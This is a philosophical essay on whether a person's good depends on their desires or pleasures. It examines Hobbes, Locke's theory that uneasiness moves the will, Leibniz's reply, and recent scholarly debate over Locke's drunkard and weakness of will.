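# Raw desire, considered happiness and relativism about the good

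## What it means to base the good on what people want or enjoy

Philosophers have long disputed whether a person's good depends on that person's own wants and pleasures. Some hold that a life goes well for the person living it to the extent that they get what they want or enjoy what they get. But if wanting or enjoying a thing makes it good for someone, it seems that nobody can be wrong about their own good, and that people with different tastes share no standard for comparing their lives. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) addressed this difficulty in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689), in a long chapter on the will (Book II, chapter xxi). He distinguished the desire that moves a person now from the happiness that the same person would endorse after examination. Later philosophers have reformulated his reply in other terms.

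"Good for a person" here means making that person's own life go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this kind of value from moral value with the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be morally good and may benefit other people, but that leaves open whether giving it is good for the donor.

In 1903, G. E. Moore argued that the notion of "my own good" is confused. Someone who calls pleasure "my own good", he said, can mean only that the pleasure is good, or that it is good that he has it, so "for me" adds nothing. If Moore were right, nobody could state the claim that different things are good for different people. The Stanford entry objects that he assumes what he needs to prove, that plain "good" is enough to express every evaluation. This objection seems correct, because someone weighing a well-paid job against living near friends is asking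 how their own life would go, not how much value the universe would contain.

### Pleasure and desire

A desire is a state of wanting something, which inclines a person to pursue it. A preference is wanting one thing more than another. Pleasure, in the wide sense used here, is any experience that feels good, whether it begins in the body or in thought. Locke insists on this wide sense, and his examples include eating and drinking, music, conversation with a friend and the discovery of truth (II.xx.18). A preference-based account of the good is any view on which a person's wants, preferences or pleasures determine what is good for that person.

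The label covers two theories. Derek Parfit drew the now-standard line between them in 1984, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* quotes his definitions: on hedonistic theories the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest, and on desire-fulfilment theories it is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. (Parfit's remaining type, the objective list theory, counts certain things as good or bad for people whether or not they want them.)

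Robert Nozick's experience machine shows how hedonism and desire theory differ. A woman who has always wanted to write a great novel plugs into a machine that gives her the experience of having written one, which she can't distinguish from the real thing. According to hedonism she lacks nothing, but according to desire theory she lacks the thing she cared about most, because she has only hallucinated writing the novel. The theories also give different answers about a man who has wanted all his life to see Venice and is bored there, since he gets what he wanted but no pleasure from it.

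Some philosophers define pleasure as experience that the subject wants to continue. The Stanford entry points out that this definition makes hedonism and desire theory hard to tell apart. Hedonists and desire theorists can also agree on which things are good for people but disagree about whether they are good because of how the experience feels or because someone wanted them. Both views place the source of goodness in the person, which is enough to raise the question of relativism.

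Locke was a hedonist. Things are good or evil, he writes, "only in reference to pleasure or pain" (II.xx.2). In his strictest usage, only pleasure is properly good, and other things count as good because they bring it (II.xxi.61). In that sense the good is the same for everybody, and Locke avoids relativism. But people have to choose particular things, such as dinners, books and careers, and which of these will please depends on who is choosing. It can also change within one life. To love grapes is just to find that their taste delights, and a change of health can end that delight (II.xx.4). Locke extends the point from food to whole ways of living. He thinks the ancient philosophers who asked whether the highest good lay in riches, bodily delights, virtue or contemplation might as reasonably have disputed whether apples, plums or nuts taste best (II.xxi.55). So when someone has to decide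 what to do, Locke's hedonism allows as much variety in what is good as any desire theory does.

### Hobbes's version

Thomas Hobbes stated the view most plainly, before Locke, when he wrote in chapter 6 of *Leviathan* (1651) that "whatsoever is the object of any mans Appetite or Desire" is what that man, for his part, calls good. The claim rests on a mechanical psychology in which external objects act on the senses and, through them, on the heart, producing small internal motions towards or away from the object. Hobbes calls the motion towards it appetite or desire, and pleasure is how that motion appears to the person who has it, so desire and pleasure are the same process described in two ways. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a creature repeats what has pleased it and comes to regard as good what it has learned to pursue.

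Hobbes himself accepts that this makes the good relative. A human body is always changing, so the same things cannot always cause the same appetites even in one man, and it is even less possible for all men to agree in desiring any one object. He holds that nothing is good "simply and absolutely", and that the nature of objects provides no common rule of good and evil. People have a common rule only where they make one, by living under a sovereign or agreeing to accept an arbitrator's decision. In chapter 11 Hobbes also denies that there is any greatest good of the kind the old moral philosophers described. By felicity he means continual success in getting whatever one desires at the time, which ends only when a person stops desiring.

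Hobbes's sentence is about what people *call* good, and it takes a further step to conclude that whatever they call good is good for them. His account is the bluntest preference-based one of the period, but even it allows that people can be mistaken. An action's effects depend on a long chain of consequences that hardly anyone can see to the end, so when people deliberate they weigh only "Apparent or Seeming Good", and whoever foresees most deliberates best.

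### Why the view attracts people

If opera bores a man, and would still bore him however much he learned about it, he may fairly ask in what sense it is good for him. Philosophers have turned this thought into the resonance constraint, a condition that any account of a person's good should meet. It requires that whatever makes a person better off be something that person favours, or would favour under certain conditions, such as being rational or informed. Preference-based accounts meet this condition automatically. Objective list theories may not, and critics call them élitist for that reason.

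But the constraint is weaker than the accounts it is used to support. Under the constraint, a thing can be good for someone only if they have a favourable attitude towards it, while under a preference-based account, the attitude alone makes it good for them. Someone could hold that friendship benefits a person only if that person cares about it, and also that friendship is good partly for reasons other than their caring. The Stanford entry calls mixed views like this hybrid accounts.

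Another objection to the whole approach, which the entry takes from Aristotle, is that people want to write a great novel because they think doing so would be good, rather than thinking it good because it would satisfy a desire. If that is right, preference-based accounts get the explanation backwards. The objection is weaker against hedonism, since it is much less odd to think that a pleasant experience is good because it is pleasant.

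### Three claims under one name

"Relativism" about a person's good can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute depends on keeping them apart.

The *no-error thesis* is the claim that whatever a person prefers is good for that person, so nobody can be mistaken about their own good. A man who orders a double espresso at eleven at night might say that it is good for him because he wants it. If the thesis is true, nothing he learns later that night, when the coffee keeps him awake, could show that he was wrong.

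According to the *variation thesis*, different things are good for different people. For example, a crowded party might leave one sister refreshed and the other so tired that she needs a day in bed.

The *no-common-standard thesis* is the claim that no standard of value binds people whose preferences differ. For example, if one brother keeps a safe job he finds dull and the other quits his to play in a band, an uncle who accepts the thesis would say that no standard could make either choice better than the other.

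People often infer one of these theses from another, usually starting from variation, which is the hardest to deny. But variation alone establishes neither of the others. Different shoe sizes suit different feet, for example, yet people regularly buy the wrong size, and a single standard, fit, applies to every buyer. Peter Railton's theory of value has the same structure. Metapsychology's review of his essay collection *Facts, Values, and Norms* describes values on his theory as "objective although relational": what is good for someone depends on that person's dispositions, and there are facts about those dispositions.

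The no-error thesis does not imply the others either. If everyone wanted the same things, each person could be infallible about their own good without that good varying from person to person. To get variation, one has to add that preferences differ. Infallibility also doesn't rule out common standards, because "a life goes better the more its owner gets what they prefer" is itself a standard that applies to everybody. To exclude it, one has to add that a rule with different results for different people doesn't count as a common standard.

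The no-common-standard thesis does not imply the others either. A person judged only by a private standard can still fall short of it, like a man who cares most about his savings but gambles them away. Ruling out such failures requires the further premise that people always prefer what their own standard favours. The thesis also does not imply that what is good varies from person to person, because different private standards might favour the same things. Two people who want quite different things today could each turn out, by their own standards, to need the same life.

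### From preference to relativism

A preference-based account does lead to all three theses once the missing premises are added. The steps below use "wanting", which a hedonist can replace with "enjoying".

1. What a person wants fixes what is good for that person, and nothing else does.
2. The wants that do the fixing are raw desires, the ones a person has at the moment, before examining their objects or consequences.
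3. People cannot fail to know what they want at the moment, and they count that, and nothing else, as good for them.
4. So whatever a person wants is good for that person, and nobody can be mistaken about their own good. (No error, from 1, 2 and 3.)
5. People want different things.
6. So different things are good for different people. (Variation, from 1, 2 and 5.)
7. A standard of value binds a person only if it rests on something that person wants.
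8. Where people's preferences differ, no standard rests on the preferences of all of them.
9. So no standard of value binds people whose preferences differ. (No common standard, from 7 and 8.)

Premise 1 is the preference-based account itself. Premise 2 usually goes unstated, and it is much less attractive once stated. The Stanford entry tests it on an angry adolescent who has been forbidden to go to a nightclub. He holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to get back at his mother. If present desire settled the matter, pulling the trigger would be good for him. Hardly anyone believes that, and the reason still concerns his desires, since nearly everything else he wants, or will want, depends on his putting the gun down.

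There is another reason to doubt premise 3. A smoker may want a cigarette and sincerely believe that it is bad for her. Premises 1 and 2 were supposed to make error impossible, but they imply that the cigarette is good for her and that her belief is therefore false. Locke's drunkard, who sees the better course but takes the worse, is in the same position.

Premise 7 gets its appeal from the resonance constraint. Premise 8 is the doubtful step in the last part of the argument, because people whose preferences differ at one level may share a preference at another. If, as Locke holds, everyone desires happiness (II.xxi.41), then the formula "choose what will make you happiest" rests on something everyone wants. A relativist will answer that the formula is empty until someone specifies what pleases whom, and that the two brothers will then get different instructions. The argument so far does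 not settle whether a shared formula with different results counts as a common standard.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* raises the worry with a moral example. Smith enjoys breaking her promises and Jones enjoys keeping hers. If "good" means only "pleasant", there seems to be no sense in which Jones is right about the good and Smith is wrong. The example conflates what is good for Smith with what is morally right, since breaking promises might be good for her and still be morally wrong. Locke had a separate account of moral rules as laws made by God, and commentators disagree about whether it is consistent with his hedonism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Moral Philosophy* reports that some find the two irreconcilable, while others hold that the law supplies the obligation and pleasure the motive. The relativism at issue here concerns Smith's own good,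 and it follows from Locke's hedonism however that dispute is settled.

The proposed escape is to keep premise 1 and give up premise 2. A person's good still depends on what that person wants or enjoys, but considered happiness determines it rather than raw desire. Considered happiness is the lasting good a person would recognise as their own after due examination, which Locke calls "true and solid happiness" (II.xxi.51). People can hold back from acting on a desire while they examine it, a power known as suspension, and they go wrong when they act too soon. The person concerned is still the judge, because the mistakes Locke has in mind are those that "every man himself must confess to be wrong" (II.xxi.62). Keeping that person as the judge is meant to satisfy the resonance constraint. Modern full-information accounts take the same approach, defining a person's good as what they would want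 if they knew enough and thought clearly.

If considered happiness determines the good, a person can want something now that is bad for them. The no-error thesis is then false, and step 4 no longer follows. The good can still vary from person to person, and Locke endorses this. He approves of the physician who told a patient with sore eyes that wine was good for him if he took more pleasure in drinking than in seeing, and bad for him if the pleasure of sight was greater (II.xxi.54).

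The distinction between raw desire and considered happiness does not directly count against the no-common-standard thesis, because premises 7 and 8 can be restated in terms of considered happiness, and two people may differ as much after examining their desires as before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless says that Locke's distinction prevents relativism in the case of Smith and Jones. For this to work, Locke needs a reason to think that Smith's happiness, once she had examined it, would favour keeping promises. According to the encyclopedia, that reason is a fixed divine law, enforced by judgment after death.

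## Locke's theory that uneasiness moves the will

Locke's reply to relativism requires that people can pursue one thing while their own considered view favours another. In the first edition of the *Essay* (1689), Locke held that people could be wrong about which course would bring them the most pleasure, but that they always chose the one that seemed best to them. In the second edition (1694), he adopted a new theory of motivation that separates what a person chooses from what that person thinks good.

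### The first edition and Molyneux's objection

In the first edition Locke held that "the greater Good" determines the will or, in his more careful wording, the appearance of greater good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* explains that he treated willing as a kind of preferring, and preferring as being more pleased with one thing than another. He also took good to be pleasure or whatever brings it, so on this view a person always wills what seems to promise the most pleasure and the least pain. A choice is therefore a reliable sign of what the person thought best when making it. If a man spends his savings on a racehorse, he thought at the time that the racehorse was the better option.

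In September 1692 Locke asked William Molyneux, a Dublin writer on optics, for criticisms he could use in a second edition. Molyneux answered in December that Locke seemed to trace sin to the understanding, and not at all to the depravity of the will. He thought it harsh that a man should be damned "because he understands no better than he does". The worry doesn't depend on belief in damnation. A doctor who bleeds a patient because he thinks it eases gout has made a mistake, and most people would blame him less than a doctor who did it out of spite. But if every bad choice were a mistake about what is best, the spiteful doctor would be acting out of ignorance too.

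Locke admitted in January 1693 that he could think of a reply that would satisfy many people but did not satisfy him (their letters appear in the same volume as the *Memoirs of the Life of the Earl of Shaftesbury*). By July he had planned a new set of sections for the chapter, and he traced his new view to a single word, having written "things" where he should have written "actions". He does not explain why the word mattered so much. A likely reason is that people can be pleased with all sorts of things but can will only their own actions. Locke writes in the revised chapter that a man might prefer flying to walking, but nobody would say that he wills to fly (II.xxi.15). If willing is not the same as being more pleased, what moves the will is an open question.

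Molyneux accepted the new scheme that September. In the preface to the second edition, Locke said that his other changes mostly confirmed or clarified what he had already said, and he identified this chapter as the one where he had changed his opinion.

### How uneasiness works

In Locke's new answer, the will is determined by some present uneasiness, usually the most pressing one (II.xxi.31). He uses "uneasiness" to mean any pain of the body or disquiet of the mind, and he finds it in fear, anger, envy and shame as well as in toothache. Satisfaction with their present state gives a person a motive to stay in it, but only uneasiness gives them a motive to change it (II.xxi.29).

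Pain always brings an equally strong desire to be rid of it. Wanting an absent pleasure is also uncomfortable, and the discomfort equals the desire, but neither has to match how good the person thinks the pleasure would be. Someone can admit that a thing is very good and not miss it at all. Locke explains that any pain a person feels now is part of their present misery, but the mere lack of a pleasure is not (II.xxi.44). Everyone lacks infinitely many pleasures, so if every lack hurt, everyone would be infinitely miserable.

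Locke illustrates this with a scholar and a lover of good food (II.xxi.43). Each admits that the other's pursuit gives great pleasure, but doesn't take it up himself because he doesn't count that pleasure as part of his own happiness. The scholar will still eat when he is hungry, though he may not care much what he eats. The other man will study once he feels ashamed of his ignorance or wants to impress his mistress. Each acts because a lack he used to ignore has begun to bother him, even though his opinion of food or learning hasn't changed.

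People usually have several uneasinesses at once. According to Locke, the one that ordinarily determines the next action is the most pressing of those the person judges removable at the time (II.xxi.40), since nobody sets out to do what they think impossible. Suppose a clerk is hungry and also has a bad toothache on a Sunday, when no dentist is open. He believes that an evening course would do more for his life than any meal, but he feels no uneasiness at lacking it. The toothache is his greatest uneasiness, but he can do nothing about it today, so he makes lunch.

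A strong desire does not always lead to action, even when the person could act on it. A man with gout wants the pain in his feet to stop, but does nothing to remove it if he fears that the illness would move to a more vital part (II.xxi.30). The word "ordinarily" also allows for cases in which people suspend a desire. Locke needs this exception to answer Molyneux. People rarely control how much discomfort they feel, so damning a man for his discomforts would be as harsh as damning him for his ignorance, but Locke can hold him responsible because he could have waited before acting.

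### Testing Locke's arguments

Locke begins with the observation that a poor man who is convinced that comfort is better than poverty will not stir as long as he is content (II.xxi.35). A defender of the first edition can reply that the man has admitted only that comfort is better than poverty, not that comfort with years of work is better than poverty with leisure. If he thinks the comfort isn't worth the work, he is still following his judgement of the greater good. The drunkard in the same section is a better example, because he confesses that what he is losing is far greater than the pleasure he drinks for.

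Even if the poor man did think the work worthwhile, his case would show only that people can recognise a good without pursuing it, not that he needed uneasiness to act. Curiosity or ambition might have moved him, and it isn't obvious that either must be painful. Locke's argument from hunger and thirst has the same problem. He reasons that God would not have given people these pains if merely contemplating the value of staying alive had been enough to make them eat (II.xxi.34). This is a good reason to think that pain is an effective motive, even without the theology, since an animal that never felt hungry might well starve, but it doesn't show that pain is the only motive.

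Locke next argues from the nature of happiness. Everyone wants to be happy, and nobody in pain is happy, so removing pain is always the first step (II.xxi.36). To support this, he claims that a little pain spoils all the pleasure a person has, but this is an exaggeration. Leibniz observes in *New Essays on Human Understanding*, his 1704 reply to Locke in dialogue form, that a person in the deepest sorrow can still take some pleasure in drink or music (II.xx.7). If pleasure and pain can coexist, someone with a headache may reasonably go to a concert before getting rid of it.

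Locke also argues that uneasiness must be what moves the will because it alone is present, and nothing can act where it is absent (II.xxi.37). Whether this argument succeeds depends on what it means for something to "determine" the will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a causal reading, on which uneasiness brings about an act of will as fear of a tiger makes someone run, from a teleological one, on which whatever determines the will is the goal a person aims at. It cites Antonia LoLordo's *Locke's Moral Man* (2012) and Matthew Stuart's *Locke's Metaphysics* (2013) for the teleological reading. Stuart's book also criticises Locke's arguments for his theory. On the teleological reading, the argument fails because goals are usually absent. The encyclopedia favours the causal reading because Locke repeatedly describes uneasiness as pushing and driving people.

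The argument has trouble on the causal reading too. A future good cannot act on anyone now, but the thought of it can, because the thought is already in the mind. Locke anticipates this reply and says that such a thought remains idle speculation until it raises a desire. That may be true, but it is the claim he set out to prove, and the point about absence no longer supports it. His own theory also relies on present feelings about absent things. A man who misses his friends is uneasy now about people who are somewhere else. If a feeling about something absent can move him, Locke needs a separate reason to deny that a judgement about something absent can too.

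Locke's argument from heaven does not depend on that point (II.xxi.38). In modern terms, suppose a believer thinks that living well gives her some probability *p* of infinite joy. If *p* is above zero, the expected value of living well is infinite, and so exceeds the value of any worldly reward, even a certain one. If the greater good in view always determined the will, she would pursue nothing but heaven. Yet many believers neglect heaven for trifles. Strong uneasiness does hold the will in this way, as when a man in violent pain, passionately in love, or bent on revenge can think of nothing else.

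A defender of the first-edition theory can reply that it concerned *apparent* good, and that heaven does not appear greater to these people when they choose. A distant joy may look small to them, or they may believe less than they profess. Locke insists that they accept the possibility of perfect happiness after death and know that they cannot have it in this life (II.xxi.44). But his evidence is what believers acknowledge, and their conduct suggests otherwise. His argument therefore works only if their words are a better guide to their opinions than their actions are.

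Locke makes it plausible that people can think one thing best and do another, especially if the drunkard's confession is sincere. His evidence that only uneasiness can move them is much weaker, and Leibniz directed his main objection at that claim.

### Leibniz's objection

Leibniz admired Locke's treatment of uneasiness but denied that desire is a form of suffering (II.xx.6). Locke's French translator had translated "uneasiness" as *inquiétude*, or disquiet, and had warned that the two words did not match exactly. Leibniz thought the French word described the facts better than the English one. In his view suffering has to be noticeable, and much of what prompts people to act is not. Appetite, for example, involves a slight disturbance of the stomach, which becomes unpleasant hunger only when it grows strong.

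In Jonathan Bennett's modernised version of the text (2005), Leibniz calls the slighter promptings "semi-sufferings", tiny urges that people are unaware of. He uses them to explain why someone turns left rather than right at the end of a lane when neither way seems better. Relieving them one after another gives small satisfactions, which can add up to a real pleasure. He thinks people are lucky not to feel them distinctly, because otherwise they would be miserable whenever they looked forward to something good. His model is the balance of a clock, called *Unruhe* in German, which also means "disquiet".

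Locke could reply that "uneasiness" already covers the mildest disquiet, since he says that "every little trouble moves us" (II.xxi.44). The dispute would then be about where discomfort begins. But stretching the term to cover urges that nobody feels would weaken his case. He invites readers to confirm by reflecting on themselves that desire is a state of uneasiness (II.xxi.32), and they cannot confirm this of an urge too small to notice. His argument that people must escape misery before they can seek pleasure would also lose its force, because an unfelt urge makes nobody miserable.

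Leibniz's account also weakens the argument from preference to relativism, which assumes that people cannot fail to know what they want at the moment. He holds that these small urges are so confused that people often do not know what they lack, although they do know what they want when they have a definite inclination or passion. Someone who wanders into the kitchen, opens the fridge and closes it again may feel restless without knowing what they want. If he is right, people can be wrong about their raw desires as well as about whether satisfying them would do them good.

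### Whether looking forward to something must hurt

A woman hums as she packs for a holiday that starts tomorrow. If someone asked whether anything was bothering her, she would say no. The pleasant thought of the holiday got her packing. Locke can't easily deny that she is enjoying herself, because he defines hope as a pleasure in the thought of something delightful that will probably come (II.xx.9). He has to say that this pleasure doesn't move her to pack.

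Locke might argue here as he does about joy. Even in joy, he says, a desire to continue the enjoyment and a fear of losing it keep the activity going (II.xxi.39). The woman wants her holiday to begin, and he might call the wait a slight strain. He could add that she would be upset if the airline cancelled her flight. But this shows only that she is liable to suffer if the trip falls through, not that she is suffering now. Leibniz describes her better when he says that desire involves "only a disposition to suffering".

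Locke's claim that uneasiness is always the motive to change is too strong if a pleasant thought can sometimes get a person to start packing. Some anticipation does hurt. Locke quotes the biblical saying that hope deferred makes the heart sick (II.xxi.32), and a child who can't sleep on Christmas Eve may be miserable.

A weaker version of the theory survives. It holds that a thing moves people only if the thought of it stirs some feeling in them now, pleasant or unpleasant, and that the strength of this feeling need not match how good they think the thing is. The woman with the suitcase may look forward to breakfast at the airport more keenly than she has ever looked forward to her pension, while knowing that the pension matters more. This version is enough for Locke's reply to relativism, which requires that motivation can differ from judgement but not that the motivating feeling be painful.

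### What a choice shows

If people act on whatever uneasiness is strongest at the time, their choices are evidence of what made them most uneasy. A choice shows what the chooser thinks best only when that is also what would relieve the strongest uneasiness. This is less likely when the good is distant, because a present pain affects the will in full, while a distant good affects it only as much as the person feels its absence.

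People's inaction is no easier to interpret than their actions. The scholar who stays away from feasts still admits that they are delightful, and a patient who has stopped looking for a cure may mind the pain as much as ever. Some uneasiness also comes from other people. Locke mentions an "itch after honour, power, or riches" that fashion, example and education have settled in us (II.xxi.45). When a man with that itch works every weekend for a promotion, an observer may learn more about what his neighbours admire than about what he thinks a good life requires.

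This theory gives Locke a reason, on his own hedonist terms, to deny that raw desires determine what is good for a person. The strength of a raw desire depends on how much the person minds lacking its object now, whereas the object's goodness depends on how much pleasure it would bring, so the two may not match. But someone who thinks repeatedly about a good may begin to miss it, and the desire can then grow in proportion to the good's value (II.xxi.46). Choices made after that kind of thought are better evidence of what a person thinks good.

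One passage in the revised chapter seems to contradict this. While arguing that people are free when they follow their own judgement, Locke writes that if a man prefers something in his present thoughts, "it is plain he then thinks better of it" (II.xxi.48). Taken strictly, this restores the first-edition view, on which every choice shows what the chooser thought best. Locke has just introduced suspension, so he may be thinking of choices that follow an examination, although he says that the will follows judgement "in every determination". Even on the strict reading, a choice would reveal only an opinion held at the moment of acting. A father who snaps at his son may think for that instant that the remark is worth making, and an hour later think that it was not. Someone who had seen only the outburst would not know which opinion he would keep after thinking it over.

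## The drunkard who sees the better course and takes the worse

Locke's fullest example of someone acting against his own judgement is the drunkard of II.xxi.35. The man sees that his health is failing and his money is running out, and that he faces disgrace, disease and eventually being too poor even to drink. Yet at the usual hour he misses his companions, feels his habitual thirst and goes to the tavern. Locke insists that the man knows what he is giving up, and confesses that even the least of it is a far greater good than "the tickling of his palate with a glass of wine". Between bouts he resolves to stop, but when the thirst returns, the greater good "loses its hold", and each visit strengthens the habit. Even as he gives in, he secretly promises himself that this is the last time.

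Locke compares the drunkard to the speaker of a line in Ovid's *Metamorphoses*, who sees and approves the better course but follows the worse. The speaker is Medea, in love with Jason against her better judgement. Philosophers call acting against one's own judgement of what is better akrasia, or weakness of will. The drunkard's promises suggest that he still holds his judgement while he acts against it. A man who decided at six that an evening out was worth the consequences, and regretted it at midnight, would have changed his mind twice without acting against his judgement.

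Glauser, in *Locke and the Problem of Weakness of the Will*, compares Locke's view with two principles from the American philosopher Donald Davidson. The first is that people who act intentionally do what they most want to do among the options open to them. The second is that people most want to do what they judge best. Together these principles imply that akrasia is impossible. Locke accepts something like the first, except while a person is suspending their desires. He rejects the second because he thinks uneasiness moves the will, and uneasiness need not match the value a person sees in a thing. This would make the drunkard easy to explain, but other passages in the same chapter complicate the explanation.

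### Why the case is a puzzle

The difficulty lies in combining four statements:

1. The drunkard correctly judges that sobriety is better for him than drinking.
2. He goes to the tavern willingly.
3. A person's will always follows their own judgement of what is best for them to do (II.xxi.48).
4. Nobody willingly makes their own life worse except through a wrong judgement (II.xxi.62).

The first three contradict one another if they concern the same judgement. The fourth is compatible with the drunkard being right about sobriety only if he is wrong about something else.

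Locke was still committed to the claim that the will follows judgement long after he had written about the drunkard. Moauro and Rickless (2019), in *Does Locke Have an Akrasia Problem?*, point out that he added his strongest statement of it for the fifth edition, which appeared in 1706, after his death, so the claim is not a leftover from the first edition.

Commentators have therefore looked for different kinds of judgement in the chapter. Locke describes one kind in his letters to Philip van Limborch, a Dutch theologian, where he says that an act of will always follows a "last judgement" that some action is better here and now. Glauser explains that this judgement may come from long reflection or from a sudden impulse. So the drunkard can think sobriety the greater good and still conclude, at the tavern door, that going in is better now.

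*Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia Revisited*, a later paper by the same two critics, Rickless and Moauro (2024), treats the last judgement as a practical one that depends on how strong the person's desires are at the time. This removes the contradiction, but a judgement that merely follows the strongest craving is a poor example of the freedom Locke defends in II.xxi.48. The proposal also does not explain why the drunkard wants sobriety less than he values it.

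### Whether he lacks the wish to stop

Ezio Vailati argued in 1990 that satisfaction with the present can keep people from wanting absent goods. On his reading, which Moauro and Rickless quote, thinking about a great good normally makes a person uneasy at lacking it, but it hardly moves someone who is comfortable. The drunkard values health and wealth above drink and company, but lacking health and wealth troubles him less than lacking drink and company. So he judges his good correctly but fails to pursue it.

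Moauro and Rickless reply that the drunkard is not comfortable. He is thirsty, he misses his friends, and he is already promising to give up drinking. They add that by "satisfaction" Locke seems to mean the absence of uneasiness. If so, satisfaction cannot explain why someone feels no uneasiness. A defender of Vailati might say that satisfaction has its effect earlier in the day. On a comfortable morning the man's health does not trouble him, so his desire for it never grows strong enough to stop him drinking in the evening. But he makes his resolutions during these sober hours, so he can't be as contented as this defence requires.

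Glauser relies instead on Locke's claim that people desire only the goods they count as a necessary part of their own happiness (II.xxi.43). Someone can judge a good to be very great without judging that they cannot be happy without it. A woman might agree that eight hours' sleep would do her more good than late-night television, and still think she manages well enough on six.

On Glauser's account, a person acts akratically when they judge one good greater than another, want the lesser one more, believe that they could pursue either, and act on the stronger desire before they finish deliberating. If they had finished, they would have found that the greater good was part of their happiness, and their desire for it would have grown to match. Glauser concludes that akrasia in Locke is relatively mild, because the judgement that people act against is not yet their all-things-considered judgement.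 If this is the drunkard's trouble, he is right about which good is greater but has not understood what his happiness requires, which more thought would show him.

Moauro and Rickless object that the drunkard must already want to be sober, or he would not make resolutions. If people desire only what they judge necessary to their happiness, he has already judged sobriety necessary to his, which is the judgement he is supposed to lack. Since he also judges sobriety the greater good, he should then want it more than drink, but he drinks in the evening, so he doesn't.

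Glauser could answer that the man has thought the matter through only halfway, and so wants sobriety only a little. Glauser's definition allows for this, since it requires only that the desire for the greater good be the weaker one. But Locke's drunkard seems to have reached the same conclusion many times. Locke does not describe him as repeatedly breaking off his deliberation, and it is hard to say what he has left to discover.

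### Present happiness against future happiness

On Moauro and Rickless's own reading, the drunkard makes two true judgements, that relief from his thirst is necessary to his happiness this evening and that sobriety is necessary to his happiness in the future. In 2019 they held that only judgements about present happiness move the will directly. A future good can affect what a person does only once it has become part of what pleases them now, which usually takes habit.

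Locke calls a person's liking for a thing their "relish" for it, and he thinks people can change it. In his examples, someone who dislikes bread or tobacco may try it for the sake of health and come to enjoy it through use (II.xxi.69). The drunkard's habits have instead given him a taste for what ruins him.

Moauro and Rickless also distinguish pains that arise without any judgement, such as hunger, from the uneasiness of thinking that one lacks something good. They count the drunkard's craving among these pains and compare it with the bodily torments that act "for the most part forcibly on the will" (II.xxi.57). The comparison suits his thirst better than his loneliness, because to miss one's companions is to want an absent pleasure, which on their own account involves a judgement.

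The comparison also risks excusing the drunkard. Locke gives the rack as one example of such a torment, and he expects God to judge mercifully people whose pain leaves them unable to think (II.xxi.53). But he adds that whatever self-control a man can manage "before a prince or a great man" he can manage alone. Nobody on the rack could ignore the pain because a king was present, but the drunkard could probably stay sober through dinner with one, so by Locke's reasoning he could also stay sober alone.

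Leisinger (2020), in *Locke's Diagnosis of Akrasia*, agrees that the contrast between present and future matters but thinks that Moauro and Rickless treat a common human failing as a law of motivation. They rely on Locke's argument that only what is present can act on the will (II.xxi.37). Leisinger replies that a desire must be present to move anyone, but its object can lie in the future. Someone can book a massage today because they want to have it tomorrow. On Moauro and Rickless's 2019 reading, that person would have to judge that making the booking was necessary to their happiness today.

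Rickless and Moauro accept Leisinger's point about the passage as decisive. They first defend their account of the massage by suggesting that the client feels uneasy now at the thought of missing it, and books it to get rid of this feeling. But they recognise that this adds an unnecessary desire. On Locke's theory, the uneasiness is already a desire for the massage, so the client can book it without also desiring to be rid of the uneasiness.

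They therefore give up the claim that only judgements of present happiness move the will directly. In the amended version, judgements of future happiness can also do so, but the desires they produce are often weaker than the person thinks the good deserves. The drunkard, for example, wants sobriety less than he values it, because a judgement about next year, unlike a present pain, comes with no sensation.

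The amended version fits the drunkard's resolutions better than the original did, but it explains less. The 2019 paper gave a reason why future goods move people less than present ones, while the amended version mostly repeats Locke's observation that they do. Rickless and Moauro concede that Locke does little to explain why the mismatch arises. In both versions, the drunkard knows his good but fails to pursue it.

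### Whether he misjudges his own happiness

Leisinger mainly objects that this makes the drunkard's trouble a failure of taste rather than of reason. On his own reading, the judgement that moves the will concerns happiness as such, undivided into present and future. The drunkard correctly judges that abstinence is his greater good. He also thinks that both abstinence and relief from thirst are necessary to his happiness, but he wrongly ranks relief as more important.

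Leisinger traces the error to what Locke calls the "weak and narrow constitution of our minds" (II.xxi.64), which lets a present pain crowd out everything else. Locke describes similar biases in belief. He imagines an intelligent Catholic, brought up to believe whatever his Church believes, who accepts transubstantiation despite what Locke regards as overwhelming evidence against it (IV.xx.10).

This reading fits well with Locke's claim that people harm themselves only through wrong judgement, since the drunkard now makes one. It also respects his claim that the will follows judgement. The difficulty is that the drunkard's two opinions contradict each other, as Leisinger himself says. Rickless and Moauro set out the contradiction in steps:

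- The drunkard believes that abstinence is a greater good for him than relief from thirst.
- Locke defines a person's good by its contribution to their happiness, so a greater good must be more important for happiness than a lesser one.
- Abstinence is therefore more important for his happiness than relief.
- If one thing is more important than another, the other cannot also be more important than it.
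- The drunkard's belief that relief is more important must therefore be false.

The two critics accept that people hold inconsistent beliefs, but say this is usually because they have not noticed the inconsistency. The steps connecting the drunkard's beliefs are so obvious that he could hardly miss them. Leisinger's comparison with the Catholic does not remove the problem. People often believe things against the evidence, but the drunkard would have to believe something that plainly contradicts another of his beliefs.

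One defence is that he never has both beliefs in mind at once, because he holds one in the morning and thirst produces the other at night. The secret promises count against this, since he makes them while he is giving in. A better defence is that relief merely *feels* more important to him at the tavern door, just as an oar half in the water looks bent to a rower who knows it is straight. Locke writes that people in pain "passionately think" nothing can exceed it (II.xxi.64). This makes the drunkard plausible, but if he does not believe that relief is more important, he has made no false judgement, and he is again moved by something other than his judgement.

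The critics also disagree about what Locke is explaining in the sections on wrong judgement. Glauser thinks that from II.xxi.57 on Locke has moved from the drunkard's problem to cases where people's desires match their judgements but the judgements are false. Rickless and Moauro similarly separate akrasia from the tendency to underrate future pleasures and pains. They imagine a second drunkard, who is mistaken but not akratic, because he goes to the tavern believing he will enjoy himself and suffer little for it. If Locke's remark about wrong judgement (II.xxi.62) is meant for people like him, it need not apply to the man who knows what drinking will do to him.

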